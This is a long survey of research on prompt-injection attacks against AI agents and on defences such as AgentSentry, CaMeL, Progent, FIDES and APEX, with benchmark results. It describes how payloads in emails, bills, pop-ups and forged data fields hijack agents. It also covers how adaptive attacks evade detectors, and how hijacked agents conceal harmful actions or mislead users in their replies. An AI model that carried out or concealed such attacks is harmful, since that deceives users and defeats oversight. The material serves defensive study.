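By default, AgentSentry runs each situation once, so S is 1 if the action disappears after cleaning and 0 if it remains. AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm if S is positive and the test prompt also reveals an instruction whose effect disappears after cleaning. It also looks for a gradual shift over three tool returns, and for an action that matches an instruction it detected earlier. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned content.

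In one test, a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The agent's next two proposed actions still served the user's request to schedule a lunch, so AgentSentry allowed them. When the agent then proposed reading the email, AgentSentry blocked the call, removed the instruction and let the agent finish scheduling the lunch. The agent completed 92.3% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo's Workspace suite with this approach, compared with 55.4% when an alarm ended the task.

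Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the checks on AgentDojo, using three kinds of fixed attack.

| Check | Agent's model | Attack success | Harmless tasks interrupted | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| AttriGuard | GPT-4o | 4.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% |
| AgentSentry | GPT-4o | 0% | 2.1% | 74.1% |
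| None | Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 57.7% |
| Task Shield | Qwen3-Max | 5.7% | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| AttriGuard | Qwen3-Max | 7.3% | 23.7% | 74.9% |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | 0% | 4.1% | 82.5% |

AttriGuard did worse here than in its developers' own tests, which used different models and left out the delegated tasks. AgentSentry's developers ran this comparison, so their system might compare less well in independent tests. The AttriGuard figures show that a check can help an agent complete far more tasks under attack than it would unprotected, but can also interfere with about a quarter of harmless tasks. An interrupted task can still succeed if the agent recovers.

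AgentSentry did less well on longer tasks, in which a payload had to persist through 3 to 24 intervening pieces of content. It let 11 of 96 attacks succeed and interrupted 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. AttriGuard let 71 of the same 96 attacks succeed. In 48 of the 96 attacks, the agent messaged the right person but included information it had collected earlier and shouldn't have shared. The final call looked legitimate, so AgentSentry had to track changes over several steps to catch most of these attacks. Without that tracking, 43 of the 48 succeeded.

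The researchers also designed attacks against AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen worked on an unprotected agent, and two of these still worked with AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as a plausible fact, so they contained no instruction for AgentSentry to remove. The researchers tested prepared variants rather than running a long automated search, and with only 19 cases, the true success rate against AgentSentry could plausibly be as high as a third.

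Both systems make the agent slower. AgentSentry increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds, and AttriGuard roughly tripled the time for attacked tasks.

### Influence and permission

Legitimate actions often depend on outside content, so that content's influence on a tool call doesn't show whether the user approved the call. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up Alice's account number to send her money, as the user asked. If outside content redirects the money to Mallory, the influence may look similar, but the user never approved that payment.

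The researchers built 24 matched cases to separate influence from permission. They kept the approved action and its details the same, and changed only whether one detail came from the user or a legitimate tool. They then calculated a score like the one in CausalArmor, a defence that removes each source in turn to estimate how much it supports an action.

Moving the detail to the tool made the harmless action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, moving the detail changed the score more than replacing the approved action with an unapproved one did. The score responded to real attacks, but a threshold strict enough to catch most of them would also flag legitimate actions that depended on a tool.

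AttriGuard had a related problem in this study, blocking 47.1% of approved actions and 36.3% of matching unapproved ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final judge was stricter with unapproved actions, but 57.5% of those passed automatically without reaching the judge, compared with 29.2% of approved ones. The researchers supplied the unapproved actions themselves, so these figures describe the check rather than the behaviour of a working agent. In a separate live test with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced the rate of the unapproved outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. It can therefore prevent many harmful outcomes even though its individual decisions are a poor guide to what the user approved.

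### Guarding the point of execution

*APEX* (October 2026) describes a check in which a language model turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads any untrusted content. The contract lists the actions the user has approved and where each detail may come from. It applies only to that request, whereas a fixed permission rule might allow every payment below a certain amount. For the banking assistant, the contract could permit one payment, with the amount and account number taken from the December bill.

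When the agent proposes an action, APEX works backwards through the contract to find the approved source of each detail. It then uses records of completed tool calls to check whether those sources produce the proposed values. An attacker who puts a new payment request in the bill still can't add a second payment to the contract.

APEX also plants unique markers in parts of outside content that an approved action should never use. If a marker appears in a proposed recipient or file name, the agent has used information that the task didn't permit, and APEX blocks the action. It can then repair the proposal using verified details or give the remaining work to a new agent.

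With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the checking model, APEX stopped every fixed attack on five of six benchmarks and all but 0.56% on the sixth. On AgentDojo without an attack, the agent completed 88.7% of tasks with no defence, 86.6% with APEX, and 43.3% with Task Shield.

APEX also stopped every attack in three adaptive tests, which covered ordinary tools, MCP servers and skills (packages of instructions and code for an agent). These attacks succeeded 48% to 86% of the time against undefended agents. *APEX* calls the attacks defence-aware, but the one on ordinary tools was AutoDojo, whose original attacker isn't told which defence is in place. A stronger test would target APEX's weak points, such as the language model's choice between several values that the contract allows.

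The contract also has to represent the request correctly. If the language model interprets the request too narrowly, APEX will block legitimate work. If a user asks the agent to carry out whatever tasks an email contains, the contract can't fully specify them beforehand because they aren't known until the agent opens the email. APEX also can't control actions that bypass the tools it monitors.

Even a correct contract can permit harm. If the user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can influence the reply without causing any forbidden action. The false account number in a bill would also pass, because the contract names the bill as the right source. AttriGuard and AgentSentry use different evidence but would have trouble with the same bill. To stop the payment, a defender would need another source for the number, such as a list of saved contacts.

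### AdaptiveVPI

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on clicks that look harmless but lead somewhere dangerous. Each attack in its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, shows an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in notice, on a copy of a real website. The destination of the pop-up's button is in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

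The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals into 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent, or 360 in all. Computer-use agents receive only a screenshot and choose where to click. Browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. The attacker wants the agent to download a file, enter text on a false sign-in page or grant a permission.

The researchers measured three outcomes:

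- Diversion: the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement: the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
- Compromise: the agent requests the file, types something on the sign-in page or grants the permission.

All three count only if they happen before a defence stops the action, except that diversion also counts if the alarm comes when the page first appears. A direct download counts only towards compromise because it needs no further page.

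The adaptive attacker was a language model that received a description of the defence and feedback after each attempt. It could make small changes to the pop-up's wording and the page backgrounds. It had up to ten search rounds per page. The researchers then ran each selected page three more times. The table gives compromise rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
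|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B (page detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (action check) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Warning from WASP (prompt) | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| In-Context Defense (worked examples in the prompt) | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adaptive attacks achieved an average compromise rate of 92.0% over 11 defences for browser-use agents and 91.9% over 10 for computer-use agents. These averages are a poor measure of how much adapting helped, because most of the defences had hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack pages. The problem with relying on fixed tests is clearest for SnapGuard. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of how visually complex the screenshot was, and the plain borders around the fixed pages had often triggered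 that check. The attacker could avoid most of the alarms by changing the page's appearance.

DeAction stopped some fixed attacks because a request for notifications or a browser extension had nothing to do with the user's task. Adaptive attacks raised the diversion rate for computer-use agents from 64.7% to 92.5%, and the compromise rate rose almost as much. On browser-use agents, DeAction did better against attacks that sought a permission, with a compromise rate of 43.3% under adaptive attack. Granting a permission is easier to recognise as unrelated to the task than typing into a sign-in form.

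The hidden destination seems to matter a lot, because DeAction reduced compromise of browser-use agents from 35.1% to zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly. But access to the page's code may not be enough, since WARD, which is designed to use that code, barely reduced the success of the fixed pages.

The researchers also ran harmless tests, using clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner. DeAction's false alarms interrupted 43 of 60 runs with browser-use agents and 5 of 60 with computer-use agents. Yet most of the fixed attacks on browser-use agents succeeded before it raised any alarm. The other detectors raised no false alarms in the harmless runs.

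After the researchers retrained the detector WARD-2B on the attack pages, these attacks no longer compromised either kind of agent. But the retrained version also flagged 76.7% of benign pop-ups on browser-use agents and 38.9% on computer-use agents, up from 1.1% on each. The benign pop-ups kept the benchmark's design but showed legitimate notices and had no malicious destination. The detector had probably learned to recognise the pop-ups' appearance more than whether their buttons led somewhere malicious.

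These results come from small open models, so they provide limited evidence about leading commercial agents. Qwen3-VL-8B served as the agent, the attacker and DeAction's judge, although DeAction's designers used a different judge. The tests also ended a run at the first blocked action, so they didn't measure DeAction's ability to correct the agent and continue. Successful pages also worked on two other open models, with average compromise rates of 84% to 95%. The benchmark counts any text entered on the false sign-in page as a compromise, even if the agent never submits a real password.

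### Attacks that leave no sign in the reply

When every automatic check misses an attack, the user may have only the agent's final reply to go on. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, published in August, divide successful attacks by what that reply reveals. After an overt success, the reply mentions the injected action. After a covert success, it describes only the user's task, which appears to have gone normally. The two rates add up to the usual one:

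attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate.

An agent's reply tends to describe its most recent work, so it can leave out something the agent did earlier. Attackers can also deliberately make covert successes more common.

Task Shield reduced both kinds of success, but many of the attacks that got past it were covert. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one established attack succeeded on 41.8% of AgentDojo's task pairs without a defence and 12.3% with Task Shield, while the covert share of successes rose from 83% to 94%. On GPT-4o-mini, about half the successes were covert with or without Task Shield. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack, and human reviewers generally agreed with it on a sample. Each test covered only one request, so a user might still notice the harm later.

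He, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a check could ask the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. The user would then learn about actions that the final reply leaves out, but only if the check flags them. If AttriGuard asked for confirmation as often as it interrupted harmless tasks in AgentSentry's comparison, users would get at least one unnecessary request in about a quarter of harmless tasks.

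## Can system design limit what a deceived agent can do?

A developer can limit what a deceived agent does by using software outside the model to control which actions the agent may take and which data those actions may use. This works well against attacks meant to trigger an action the user didn't request, even if the model is completely deceived. It works less well when the attacker supplies false data for a requested action. The designs with the strongest guarantees also stop agents from finishing many ordinary tasks, because those tasks often depend on information from outsiders.

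### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison discusses one of their examples in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker can edit those notes.

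1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but never the notes or any other untrusted text. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_document(document, address)
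```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. It has no tools, and the program can require each answer to have a certain form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter stores each answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags, so the address is marked as coming from the notes.
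5. The interpreter fetches the document.
6. Before sending it, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the tool call and the tags on its arguments, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could allow known addresses and have the software ask the user about any other.

Willison proposed the split between the two models in 2023, but CaMeL's designers pointed out that it is not enough. The attacker can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without reading the notes. But the attacker can replace Bob's address, and the program would then send the document to the wrong person. The tags and the policy are meant to catch this.

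CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the program, and that no tool call runs if a policy forbids the data in it. This holds only if the user's request contains none of the attacker's text, the tags are correct and the policies are well chosen. A user who pastes part of a malicious web page into the request would give the attacker access to the privileged model.

The tags are hard to get right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that changes a variable only if a secret account balance is below some threshold. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens, but not if the program skips it. The program can then send out the unchanged variable, which reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. The paper also reports that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an untracked loop that retries after a failure. Whether a policy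 blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Both leaks need a particular kind of program, which an outsider can't write directly, so they are better evidence of gaps in the guarantee than of a practical attack.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises earlier results showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. In later tests, other researchers also found that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but with a large loss in task performance.

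*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for CaMeL on all four AgentDojo suites. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (29.9%). With Progent, a less restrictive defence described below, it completed 59. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.2's utility at 36.5% with CaMeL's strictest setting and 86.5% without a defence. They had extended CaMeL's policies to also cover the agent's final answer, which may account for some of the loss.

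Most of the loss seems to come from the policies rather than from dividing the work between two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on the 21 tasks of AgentDojo's Slack suite.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

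Models much better than those of 2024 therefore didn't solve the problem. The paper's own system, ELBA, also fell from 14 to 18 completed tasks to only 8 to 10. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policies halved CaMeL's utility in the Banking suite too. The comparable performance reported in the earlier summary is closer to these tests' results with the policies off, when nothing would stop the document from going to a false address.

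The loss may not be inevitable. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers how labels spread through a program, but not whether the developer labelled the right data as untrusted.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

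CaMeL requires extra engineering work, starting with the tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for that output without seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers therefore have to add the format of the returned data to every tool description, which it calls a modest, one-time job. Developers also have to write the policies and keep maintaining them.

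A policy failure can also waste a lot of work, because CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. An agent might analyse an alert at length and then fail at the last step because its plan never included asking for approval. Their system converts the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take, and checks the rules on all of them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and repairs the plan. Because of the simplification, some safe plans fail the check.

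### Privilege rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a rule check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule may allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. The software checks each call without using a language model and blocks any call that no rule allows.

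A fixed set of rules would be too loose for some tasks and too tight for others, so a language model writes rules for each request. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the proposed rules P′ satisfy

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the new rules give the agent no additional permissions, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Even if a payload fools the model that writes the rules, the payload can't give the agent new permissions without approval.

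This guarantee covers changes to the rules, but not whether the original rules were strict enough. It also doesn't cover text the agent writes without calling a tool, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as the provider attacks described earlier, in which the agent promotes one acceptable option over another.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same. In this test, the software approved every request for new permissions to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and every new permission, no attack succeeded. When the first set of rules was never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

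Results were worse when weaker models wrote the rules. In *SPILLWAY*, Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) tested agents running on GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, and had each agent's own model write its rules. On average, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time, and utility without an attack fell from 54.0% to 43.7%. Payloads that AutoDojo had optimised against Progent succeeded in 10% to 12% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

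People can write the rules instead, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this as error-prone. In a second benchmark, most attacks that got past Progent used malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi, He and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust. When the researchers used this knowledge to write rules by hand, the rules stopped every attack.

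### Information-flow labels

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method from computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are

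readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read x, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read y, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES can enforce two policies. The first allows an important action only if trusted data determined it. The second allows a message to go to a group only if everyone in the group is permitted to read its contents. The second policy alone wouldn't stop a payload from triggering a message, but it would keep private data from reaching the attacker.

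An ordinary agent does badly under these policies because everything it produces after reading an outsider's email counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables and giving the main model only the variables' names. The main model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer questions about it.

Some decisions depend on the hidden data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model first outputs yes or no, and the main model receives only that answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can cause an unwanted event or a wrong date, but can't make the agent do something else.

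Costa and colleagues tested these ideas on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives utility without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the policies on, no attack made either kind of agent take a forbidden action. FIDES recovered much of the lost utility in three suites. It did worse in the Travel suite because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised FIDES's utility there to 68%.

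The test made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a real developer doesn't know where attacks will appear. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the private data that led to those calls. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent has read something private.

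SPILLWAY, Lim and colleagues' system, checks only where an action is going. Many tools return structured data, which might, for example, put an email's sender in a separate field from its body. An outsider can usually write anything in the body but has less control over the sender field. If an address appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request, SPILLWAY normally accepts it only if a read-only tool returned it in such a field and it doesn't also appear in free text.

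This rule would block a reply to an address that the attacker wrote in an email's body, however persuasive the wording. It would also block the message to Bob, whose address is in the text of the notes. So fixed rules allow some addresses that the user pointed to indirectly, and a small language model can approve some blocked calls. Either exception could still let a false address through. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like an injection before the agent reads it. Without this step, the small model approved a payment to the attacker when the user asked the agent to pay a bill.

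AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY in 2,847 trials on three older or small models. Without an attack, agents using SPILLWAY had a utility of 52.2%, compared with 54.0% for undefended agents. On harmless tasks with one of the models, SPILLWAY added less than half a second and less than one model call per task. In two suites, Progent added about two seconds and 6 to 9 calls.

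Lim and colleagues also replayed payloads from a trained attacker, and these succeeded 0.6% of the time. But nobody had optimised the payloads against SPILLWAY, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would resist an attacker who had studied it. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker can write to the structured fields, and it doesn't cover false content sent to the right person.

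### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

Like the contract in *APEX*, CaMeL's program can't cover tasks that are unknown until the agent opens an email. It can only include choices that are predictable from the user's request, such as creating an event if there is a meeting request.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions could solve them regardless of what the data contained. By their percentages, about 20 of the 97 tasks needed a plan that depended on the data. Nearly half of the Banking and Slack tasks needed such a plan, compared with only 5% of the Workspace tasks. Several Banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks these tasks because an untrusted file would otherwise determine the payment.

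Progent lets the agent continue if someone approves the new permissions. In Shi, He and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list requires reading more emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission for both. One of those emails contains a malicious instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission. The solver can detect that the to-do list and the malicious instruction both add permissions, but it can't determine which additions the user would want.

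### Sandboxes and restricted combinations

A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a separate virtual computer, in which the agent's programs can reach only certain files and network addresses. If the sandbox has no flaws, a hijacked agent can't touch anything outside it. Sandboxing is one of the few defences that also help against a tool with malicious code, whereas FIDES and SPILLWAY both assume that the tools are not malicious.

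A sandbox permits both good and bad uses of whatever is inside it, so an agent that needs the user's email account can still send the wrong email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore treats sandboxing and CaMeL as complementary, since a sandbox sets permissions for the whole system, while CaMeL checks each call based on where its data came from.

Developers can also restrict which abilities an agent has at the same time. An attacker can steal data through an injection only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction in the payload.

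This restriction works only if the developer recognises every way data can leave the system. Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search can have effects that outsiders observe, for instance in a website's visitor statistics. The restriction also protects only against data theft, so an agent that can't communicate with outsiders may still delete the user's files if a payload contains that instruction.

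The request to send Bob a document needs all three abilities, as does much of what people want from an assistant. Costa and colleagues' table suggests how much less useful a blanket restriction could make an agent. Their ordinary agent with policies could take few important actions after reading untrusted text, and its utility in the Slack suite fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

A developer can limit the damage from a deceived agent by dividing a task's abilities among separate agents. Willison describes a pattern for searching files in which a separate agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. Malicious instructions in one file can get that file included in the results, but they can't influence the decision about any other file. The agent that combines the files still needs protection if it reads their text.

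### False data inside an allowed plan

Choi and colleagues studied attacks they call agent data injection, in which the agent keeps doing what the user asked but mistakes the attacker's text for data from a trusted source. For example, a tool may return a comment with its author's name in one field and its text in another. The author field is reliable because the website fills it in. But if the attacker writes a comment whose text imitates the structure of the data, the model may treat part of that text as a second comment by someone else.

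Let D_T be the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and a the attacker's text, which is inside D_U. Given the instructions I, the model M then behaves almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

M(I, D_T, D_U + a) ≈ M(I, D_T + a, D_U).

In an ordinary injection, the model would behave as if a were part of I. Conventional software wouldn't make this mistake because it follows the data format's exact rules, but a language model can treat even a rough imitation of the format as real.

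The researchers demonstrated this on three commercial coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents ran a stranger's command that appeared to come from a project's maintainer. They also accepted a malicious code change because they mistook harmless code in its description for the code they were supposed to review. All three companies acknowledged the reports.

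They then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on GPT-5.2. Ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time, even without any added defence.

| Defence | What it does | Success of false-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injections in the text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Judges whether actions match the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then runs the tools separately | 40.7% |
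| Random field names | Adds a secret code to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Separates planning from reading | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal setting | Also tracks data and applies policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Applies rules to each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

A fixed plan gave limited protection because these attacks don't need to change the plan. CaMeL in its normal setting did little better than CaMeL without policies. Choi and colleagues traced this to a programming error that removed the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Progent's rules stopped an attack only if they happened to restrict the value the attacker had changed.

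The strict setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks under it. Random field names reduced utility much less, to 83.3%. An attacker must guess the code to forge a field convincingly. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history that the agent had to total.

Better labels can't settle every case. If the user says that Bob's address is in the notes, the user has chosen the notes as the source, and a policy that rejects them makes the task impossible. The false account number in a bill poses the same problem.

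### Asking the user

Most of these designs leave the hard cases to the user. Requiring confirmation guarantees that an action won't run unless the user agrees to it, but this protects users only if they have accurate information and read the request carefully.

Human approval can recover some of the utility lost under strict policies. In AgentDojo tests of a permission system, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that utility fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approval. Real users would take time to answer and would sometimes be wrong.

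People who are asked to approve many actions tend to start approving them without thinking. The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among the system's limitations, and Willison adds that even experts have careless moments, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A system should therefore rarely ask for approval. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, although the share could be higher for people whose work often involves following instructions in documents.

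A careful user can still approve an attack if the agent's explanation is wrong. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask by default before running a shell command, and they asked during Choi and colleagues' attacks. But the agent also displayed its reasoning, which presented the command as the maintainer's fix. The researchers conclude that a user would probably approve it, though they didn't test this on people. When AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the researchers' AgentDojo attacks to a human, it gave the real reason in only one case.

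A more useful request would show where the important values came from, such as "this address comes from the meeting notes, and you have never written to it before". CaMeL's interpreter already records each value's source in its tags, whereas an ordinary agent would have to rely on the model to report it.

Approval requests are the most visible of these defences in commercial products. Choi and colleagues note that OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, gives page elements random identifiers, which makes it harder for an attacker to forge a button. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are both available as research code.

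## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Attacks on agents released in 2025 and 2026 succeed from less than 1% to more than 75% of the time. The rate depends on the model, the type of task, the number of attempts the attacker gets and the safeguards around the agent. Newer models have resisted more of the attacks in Gray Swan's saved collections, but researchers have still hijacked products that run on recent models. Criminals have begun planting payloads on real websites, although a July 2026 report of two such campaigns identifies no victims.

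### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests that pay people to find attacks on AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%).

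The contest had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as online shopping, finance or healthcare in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

1. The organisers had already written the conversation up to the point where the agent reads outside content. The participant could see all of it.
2. The participant also knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, and wrote a payload for one marked place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file.
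3. The agent worked for a single turn, in which it could call several tools.
4. If the participant submitted the attempt for judging, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model usually scored the agent's final reply.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains a payload meant to make the agent mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. All the harmful actions were related to the agent's task in this way, which makes them harder to recognise than unrelated requests.

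Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, so even at a 0.5% success rate they hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

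Attacks succeeded most often against tool-use agents (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The order varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both most vulnerable during computer use, where 16.2% and 1.1% of attempts succeeded, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents resisted attacks better because their scenarios came from real coding sessions and may have resembled the models' safety training.

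A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attacks. In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. In this contest, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

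Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models participants attacked. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't deliberately favour or target one company.

### Why most attacks also had to stay hidden

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also concealed the injection and the harmful action. The language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on concealment and up to two other criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the language model, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model.

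This requirement cut the success rate by about half for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about three quarters for Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about 53% of those, for an overall rate of 8.5%. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply passed only 23.7% of the time.

Whether that makes the published rates too low depends on which outcomes a defender cares about. A payment to a stranger is harmful even if the agent mentions it afterwards, but a user who reads about it immediately may be able to reverse it. The contest measured the outcome that is hardest to fix, much like the covert successes that Lee and colleagues counted on AgentDojo.

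The way the organisers counted attempts also lowered the success rates. Participants could try a payload, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of the 272,000 attempts, but the success rates use all 272,000 as the denominator. An early experiment that a participant never expected to work therefore counts as a failed attack.

Other features of the contest made attacks easier than they would be in practice, where an attacker seldom knows what the user and agent have said to each other or a particular email's ID number. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed. The contest also didn't allow attacks that develop over several turns.

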